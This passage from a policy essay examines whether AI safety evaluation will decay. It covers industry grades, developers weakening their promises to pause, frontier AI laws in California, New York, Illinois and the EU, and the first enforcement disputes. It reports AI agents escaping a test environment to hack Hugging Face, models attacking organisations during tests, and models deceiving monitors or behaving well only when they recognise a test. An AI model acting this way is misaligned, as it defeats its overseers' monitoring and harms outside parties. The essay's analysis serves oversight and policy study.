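| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

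Four companies' overall grades fell and one rose. Small changes in grades mean little, because the panel had a new member and the institute had added indicators unrelated to testing, on safety incidents and military work. The differences between companies are more informative. Five of the nine had published a safety framework, and the four without one received the lowest grades for risk assessment.

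The reviewers criticised even the leading companies' evaluations. No company had run a controlled trial on its main model to measure how much it helped people to cause harm. Almost none had its evaluations independently reviewed. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time, so those tests could still affect the public release but not the decision to use the model inside the company.

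The institute grades companies but has also long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. A company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's policy, because one indicator is whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Mistral complained that the method penalised developers that let customers download and adapt their models, because those customers can add their own safety controls.

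### Weakened commitments to pause

The index's most important finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. This finding depends less on the reviewers' opinions than its other findings do, because anyone can check it by comparing the companies' old and new frameworks.

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version |
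|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever its safety procedures could not keep up | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Release a model only if its risk after safeguards is medium or lower | Halt development at the "critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but possibly adjust requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
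| Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold | First changed to a plan that "may involve" a hold, then removed |
| Meta | Stop development at the "critical" level and withhold release at the "high" level | Continue development or release "with mitigations" |

The promise to stop development has weakened more clearly than the check before release, though OpenAI still promises to halt in some circumstances. Sources disagree about Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute found no commitment to pause in the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the same version among those with conditions for halting both development and deployment. The current version still allows a public release only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

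A promise to pause is the consequence a developer attaches to its own test results, not an analysis requirement itself. The four developers kept their own testing requirements but loosened what happens if a model does badly, which makes the tests less likely to change a decision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does, and that if one paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

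A lone pause backfires only if it adds more risk elsewhere than it removes, which depends on how competitors respond. Suppose a careful developer adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless one adds 6, for a total of 8. The careful one pauses, and its customers and researchers move to the careless one. If the careless developer's contribution rises to 9 points, the pause has increased the total risk by 1 point. If it rises only to 7, the pause has reduced the total by 1 point. These effects are very hard to measure, and the company judging them loses money if it pauses, so its conclusion deserves some suspicion.

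Anthropic (2026) gave two other reasons when it announced the change. One was that the tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

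The other reason was that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the RAND research organisation, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

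The other developers' reasoning seems similar, as far as they have explained it. OpenAI says in its framework that it will relax its requirements only if it admits this publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' involvement, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

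The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises were worth anything. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Anthropic changed its policy before the promise was tested. It says it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while less careful competitors continued. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support the option of slowing or pausing development if the leading companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

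### Evidence against a simple decline

Developers expanded other parts of their frameworks while weakening their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as deadlines under US state and EU laws approached.

In its April 2026 framework, Meta dropped the word "stop", but it also added loss of human control as a risk category and promised a report on risks and safeguards for each major release. In an update the same month, Google DeepMind expanded its section on models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months.

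Anthropic's two current policies suggest that the law had some influence. The company has a voluntary policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements. Only the compliance framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, although an earlier version of the voluntary policy listed cyber operations among its threats. Anyone who read only the voluntary policy would conclude that Anthropic had dropped cyber operations, when it had moved them to the legally required document.

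The leading developers also kept testing their models and publishing the results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in 2025, reported tests in all three of the company's risk categories. Based on these tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had reached the "high" threshold, so OpenAI had to add safeguards before release. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards for the first time in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

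Legal deadlines may explain the fuller frameworks, but so may the models, which became much more dangerous in the same period. In early 2026 Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in almost every major operating system and browser. Developers would have had more to test for even if no legislature had acted. The legal explanation also fits Mistral poorly, because it is based in the European Union and has published no framework, though EU rules focus more on what developers report to the regulator than on what they publish.

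### Why testing lasted longer than the promises to pause

Cost best explains which parts of the system weakened. A test takes staff time and computing power, but a long pause could lose a developer its customers and market position. The developers kept the tests but loosened their promises to pause, and they mostly cited competition as the reason. They also do least on work that mainly helps outsiders, such as arranging independent reviews and publishing enough detail for others to repeat a test.

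The view that analysis disappears only when nobody uses it explains why internal testing survived, but not why independent reviews are so rare, since governments and researchers clearly want them. Executives need to know whether a model can help people hack or build weapons before they decide who may use it, and the results of internal tests have changed which safeguards they applied. Ambiguous results are less useful, which is part of Anthropic's case for moving away from fixed thresholds.

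Enforcement can't explain why the testing began. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, a month before the federal reporting duty, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. The developers may have hoped to influence future laws or avoid stricter ones, and Anthropic has said it wanted its policy to inform legislation. Enforcement fits the later record better, since frameworks became fuller as legal deadlines approached, and more developers agreed to government testing when stricter controls seemed possible. But only the four companies that promised to pause could enforce that promise, and all four weakened it.

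## Whether mandatory AI safety evaluation would decay

Four laws give outsiders some power over what the leading AI developers test and publish. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and regulators gained the power to fine developers under the European Union's AI Act that August. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's SB 315 start a year later. None of these laws is old enough to have decayed, so a forecast has to rely on their wording, their first disputes and the record of older analysis requirements.

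### What the laws require

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the fullest duties | Over 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | At least 10^25 operations, or designation by the EU's AI Office |
| Content | Safety framework, risk summary at each release | Same | Same, plus an annual audit | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
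| Reviewer | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Independent auditor, state emergency agency | AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The three state laws share much of their wording. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Each time it releases a new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that the model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

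None of the three laws specifies a test that developers must run. According to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025), the first version of an earlier California bill required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that they lacked hazardous capabilities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the assessment of dangerous capabilities and to summarize the assessments it carried out under its own framework. A developer whose framework calls for only five tests therefore has to report only those five.

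The law also lets developers decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, though their frameworks must explain how they make that decision. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would be more explicit about such discretion. Its conditions for releasing a model would not apply if the developer did not reasonably foresee a material difference from a model it had already evaluated.

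Outsiders usually have to estimate how much computing power a developer used, so the computing threshold is less objective than it looks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates that put only three models, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, above 10^26 operations and about 15 more above 10^25. By those estimates, the state laws would cover three models and the EU's strictest duties would cover about 18. The true number above 10^26 may be higher, since Anthropic prepared a compliance document for SB 53 although none of its models was among the three. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, coverage of dangerous models could fall without any change to the law. The EU's AI Office can respond by designating smaller models itself. In California, a state department will recommend updates every year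 from 2027, but only the legislature can enact them.

New York gives the regulator slightly more control than California does. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to send the new office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another schedule agreed with the office, whereas California lets developers specify another "reasonable" schedule themselves. The New York office can also write rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

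Illinois alone requires an independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that from 2028 an outside firm must check each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the act, and the developer must publish a redacted report. The state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer from tying the auditor's pay to the findings. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework but does not have to judge whether that framework is strict enough.

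The EU comes closest to requiring safety evaluation itself, because its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, though it gives little detail on how. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. The code requires outside evaluation, but CSIS points out that a developer can go without it if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the developer can't find qualified evaluators. Unless the AI Office checks how developers use these exceptions, both could let developers decide for themselves whether they need outside evaluation.

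### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could remove all three state laws at once. In 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. President Trump then ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. Congress has not done so. The White House proposal contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks, so adopting it as written would remove the state requirements without replacing them.

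The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would instead strengthen outside checks. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the federal government would license independent organisations to audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea.

Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules instead of its own, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the federal rules must be at least substantially equivalent, including on independent audits. This condition protects the audit requirement only if Congress lets states keep their own laws.

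### Developers write the standards that bind them

The argument that these duties would decay starts from the fact that AI companies write their own safety frameworks. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, makes the case in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, for example, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

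SB 53 was not yet in force then. Today California could fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, though xAI could still make the same argument about what its rule covered.

Making frameworks enforceable may also encourage developers to promise less. Suppose a developer releases five models a year and promises 20 specific tests for each. If its staff mistakenly miss two of the 100 tests, it breaks its framework twice and could owe up to $2 million in California. A competitor that promises only "appropriate" testing could run the same 98 tests and owe nothing.

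Anthropic's two documents fit this pattern to some extent. Gallagher calls the framework Anthropic wrote for SB 53 significantly thinner than its voluntary policy, because the framework defines levels of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards. The framework does cover some risks that the voluntary policy doesn't.

Strict thresholds can also bias the people who apply them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But even an honest evaluator may demand more evidence for a finding that would stop a product launch than for one that would allow it. World Bank staff similarly had little reason to look hard at a project the Bank had already decided to fund.

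Legislators weakened some of these requirements before they took effect. An earlier text of the RAISE Act required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also set fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq. The final act requires no audit, and its fines are a tenth as large. California's legislature added and then removed an audit requirement. Illinois lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, according to the local radio station Rewind 93.5, though some lesser duties still begin in 2027.

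The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and enforcement of those began on schedule, so the delay is only indirect evidence about whether mandatory safety evaluation would decay.

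These changes show that developers and their allies can influence what a law requires. They are weaker evidence of decay, because bargaining over a bill is different from losing interest in a law after it passes. Some changes strengthened the requirements. Illinois adopted the audit after California and New York had dropped it, and New York's final act lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths to 50 and added the risk of losing control of a model.

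### Small fines and expensive delays

A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026. For a company that size, the same fine is about 0.005 percent of annual revenue.

The more important comparison is with the cost of obeying. Suppose a test result is worrying and the developer's framework calls for a four-week delay while staff add safeguards. Suppose also that the delay costs the company 10 percent of the revenue it would have earned in those weeks:

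**cost of delay = annual revenue × (28 ÷ 365) × 0.10**

The table treats a euro as worth a dollar.

| Annual revenue | Cost of the delay | State fine for a first violation | Largest EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $3.8 million | $1 million | $15 million |
| $20 billion | $153 million | $1 million | $600 million |

Here, the cost c in the inequality b + p·s ≥ c is the cost of the delay. Even if the developer is certain to be caught (p = 1), the state fine is too small to make either company wait. The larger company would need to commit about 52 violations in New York or Illinois before its fines reached $153 million. The EU's fine grows with the company, so for both companies waiting is cheaper if the chance of the maximum fine is above about 26 percent.

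The 10 percent figure is invented, and a delay may postpone sales rather than prevent them. Besides paying fines, a company that ignores its own safety rules may also lose customers or face other lawsuits. Still, the gap is so wide for the largest developers that the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure.

Publishing a summary costs far less than delaying a product. A $1 million fine and the bad publicity may well be enough to make developers produce the documents. These laws are therefore more likely to become hollow than to lapse. Developers could publish a report with every release but avoid writing anything into their frameworks that would force them to wait.

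### The first disputes over compliance

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. If the complaint is right, OpenAI broke SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect.

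In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that this model lacked that ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

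The Midas Project answered that a less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's top scores on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the framework was unambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI wrote the condition, interpreted it and chose the tests that decided whether it applied. It may have been right about what it had meant, but it had much the same power as an American agency that certifies that its own rule will not affect small firms. California's law improved on the earlier voluntary promises in one respect, because the complaint could go to an official with the power to impose a fine, although that official could act only after the release.

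One dispute with Google was over whether an update needed a new evaluation. In February 2026, Google released a version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, the company first pointed to its evaluation of the older model, then said its additional tests had confirmed that the new version was safe. A week later it published a report on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

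If Google did run the additional tests, the evaluation did not lapse, but the public could not see it when the product came out. SB 53 requires the report no later than the release, so a week's delay would violate the law if the model was new or substantially modified and exceeded the computing threshold. Outsiders could not establish either condition with certainty.

### Enforcement after the Hugging Face attack

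In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. These incidents prompted more official action than any missing report had.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026) published a letter in which several states told OpenAI that it might have broken the law. The letter cited news reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that OpenAI ran so many evaluations so quickly that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. If those reports are accurate, a coverage rate would not reveal that OpenAI could not always absorb the results of its evaluations.

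California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major developer had identified and that it had been open about what happened, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

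Bonta's claims of public nuisance and unfair competition rest on laws much older than SB 53. They carry a smaller fine, $2,500 per violation according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so 400 violations would equal one maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53. But the state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Both remedies could cost a large company far more than the SB 53 fine.

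SB 53's duty to report incidents may not cover an attack like this. An incident that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage must be reported only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that a break-in at another company doesn't meet that test.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, less than a month after gaining its powers. Some asked about safety, security and independent evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It is also building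 secure facilities to test models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports, so it would depend less on the developers' own results.

The Commission has moved quickly for a new regulator, but it has not yet fined anybody for a poor evaluation. It prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice". Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act applies to models that are still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, one official said that it applies once a model escapes and affects the European market. On that reading, a developer could neglect internal testing without breaking the act until something went wrong.

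Some of the early evidence is more encouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them publicly, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. This was just before the Commission could fine them, so they may have been preparing for its new powers, or they may have thought it right to tell the authorities. California apparently got less cooperation. It alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

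### Reasons the duties might last

Developers already rely on their internal tests when they release a model, so those tests would probably continue without a law. Work that mainly benefits outsiders, such as publishing results and independent evaluation, depends most on the law.

Employees can help enforce that part. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report problems internally. California employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Because employees know which tests their company skipped, they can raise the chance of detection at almost no cost to the state. Illinois has similar protections, but New York has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier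 AI Safety Law* (2026). Whistleblowers are much less useful if the framework is vague, because it is harder to say that anyone broke it.

The Illinois auditor should have access to the unredacted documents, which no customer or campaign group has. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Even if the fee can't depend on the findings, an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. And while an audit can stop a developer from ignoring its framework, the developer can still write a weak one. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably pass Anthropic's legal framework, for example, because it is easy to satisfy.

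Private parties have less power under these state AI acts than under NEPA. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, and only the attorney general can seek SB 53's fines. A heritage group was able to sue over the Washington golf course, but a group like the Midas Project can publish a complaint and can't sue the developer under these acts. Enforcement therefore depends on a few public officials, all of whom have other work and some of whom face elections.

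California's suit shows that such officials will act after a spectacular failure, but it is much less certain that they will put the same effort into pursuing a missing paragraph in a routine report.

### Tests that go out of date

A stricter law could name the tests that developers must run and the scores that would stop a release. This would remove much of their discretion, but AI tests can become useless quickly. Google's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31.1 to 84.6 percent between two versions of Gemini 3. Once every new model scores close to 100 percent on a test, the scores no longer show which models are more dangerous. Anthropic had this problem with its quick tests of biological knowledge.

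If legislators had written those tests into a statute, developers would have to keep running them until the legislature changed it. Coverage would be 100 percent, but nobody would learn anything new from the results. The requirement would become hollow without any bad faith or neglect. Unlike the World Bank's analysis, which often came too late, these tests could be done on time and still measure the wrong thing.

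Some dangers have no good test. OpenAI's indirect measures of long-range autonomy may have been the best available, but they left a lot of room for judgement in deciding whether costly safeguards applied.

Models that can tell when they are being tested create a further problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 percent of real tasks. It recognises 90 percent of test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate would be

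**0.10 × 4% = 0.4%**

In 1,000 test tasks, evaluators would expect to see four cases of misbehaviour instead of 40. They could follow the required procedure exactly and still underestimate the problem tenfold. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce random error but would not correct the underestimate.

The state laws treat some cases of a model deceiving its developer as reportable incidents. They exclude deception during a test meant to provoke it, which is sensible because a good test would otherwise generate many incident reports. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models conceal misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors. It also cites the company's own research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If both points are right, good results from an unchanged set of tests will become less reassuring as models improve.

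The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed tests may be a strength because technologists can update their methods faster than legislators can. That is a good reason to keep tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to let each developer choose its own. Gallagher points to accounting, where a specialist private body writes the standards under a federal regulator's oversight, so a company does not write the rules for its own audit. Licensed auditors or the EU's planned test facilities could play a similar role for AI if they had enough expertise and could replace their tests without waiting for a new law.

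Such a body would also have to explain why it retired a test. Retiring a test that every model passes is good maintenance, but a developer might also retire one because its next model would do badly on it.

### Where the comparison with public agencies breaks down

AI developers that delay a product to evaluate it can lose customers to rivals, a risk USAID missions did not face when they delayed projects for evaluation. Developers therefore have more reason than most agencies to resist analysis that slows a decision. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, warned that competitive pressure could lead companies to release products they had not tested enough, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Competition is also a reason to want a law, because a developer can accept an expensive duty more easily if its rivals have to meet it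 too.

Governments can punish companies more easily than their own departments. GAO can criticise an agency that skips its reviews, but the agency will keep much the same budget the next year. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its turnover or make it withdraw a model. The enforcement view is therefore more hopeful for AI than the American federalism order would suggest, provided regulators are willing to use such powers.

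There are also very few developers to watch. GAO had to search through thousands of rules to find a handful of federalism assessments, but one official could read every safety report that the leading AI developers publish in a year. The small number of developers also causes problems. CSIS notes that largely the same companies advise legislators in every jurisdiction, and regulators need their cooperation to understand the models. If five reports are due, a single missing one also lowers the coverage rate by 20 percentage points.

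AI safety evaluation changes faster than any of the older kinds of analysis. A method for valuing a road can stay useful for decades, but a safety test may be outdated within months. Evidence from USAID or the World Bank is therefore a better guide to whether developers will keep producing reports than to whether those reports will stay informative.

AI failures are also more visible than the effects of skipped aid evaluations. When an aid agency skips an evaluation, the harm is usually a slightly worse project somewhere else several years later. The Hugging Face attack made the news immediately, and within four months it had led to a lawsuit and a series of European inquiries. More incidents could keep enforcers interested, as missing aid evaluations never did. A long period without incidents could cause them to lose interest, even if the risk had not fallen.

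### Early signs of decay

Several changes would suggest that the duties were decaying before a developer openly stopped complying. Each could also have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tests or kinds of risk | Successive reports by the same developer | Every model now passes the old tests |
| More releases without a new assessment | Product announcements compared with safety reports | The updates are minor |
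| Reports that appear after the release | Publication dates | A genuine emergency, such as a security fix |
| More waivers of outside evaluation | Reasons developers give under the EU code | A shortage of qualified evaluators |
| Vaguer promises or higher danger thresholds | Changes to frameworks, with the published justification | Better evidence about the risk |
| More redactions | Transparency and audit reports | More sensitive findings |
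| No penalties despite credible complaints | Lawsuits and formal proceedings | The complaints were wrong |

The most useful single measure would be a coverage rate that does not depend on the developer's view of which updates matter. Suppose a developer makes ten releases in a year, decides that four are substantial, and publishes a risk summary for each of the four. Coverage is 100 percent by the developer's count but 40 percent across all ten releases. Some of the other six probably needed no new assessment, so the 40 percent figure understates compliance. A fall from 40 to 20 percent the following year would still be worth investigating, especially if the models' scores had kept rising.

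SB 53 makes some of this easier to monitor. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can compare versions. But developers send their summaries of the risks from internal use to state officials in confidence, so only those officials will know if a developer starts sending them every six months instead of every three. The public also won't be able to tell from the states' annual reports on safety incidents which developer has stopped reporting, because the incident data will be anonymous and combined. California's first report is due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029.
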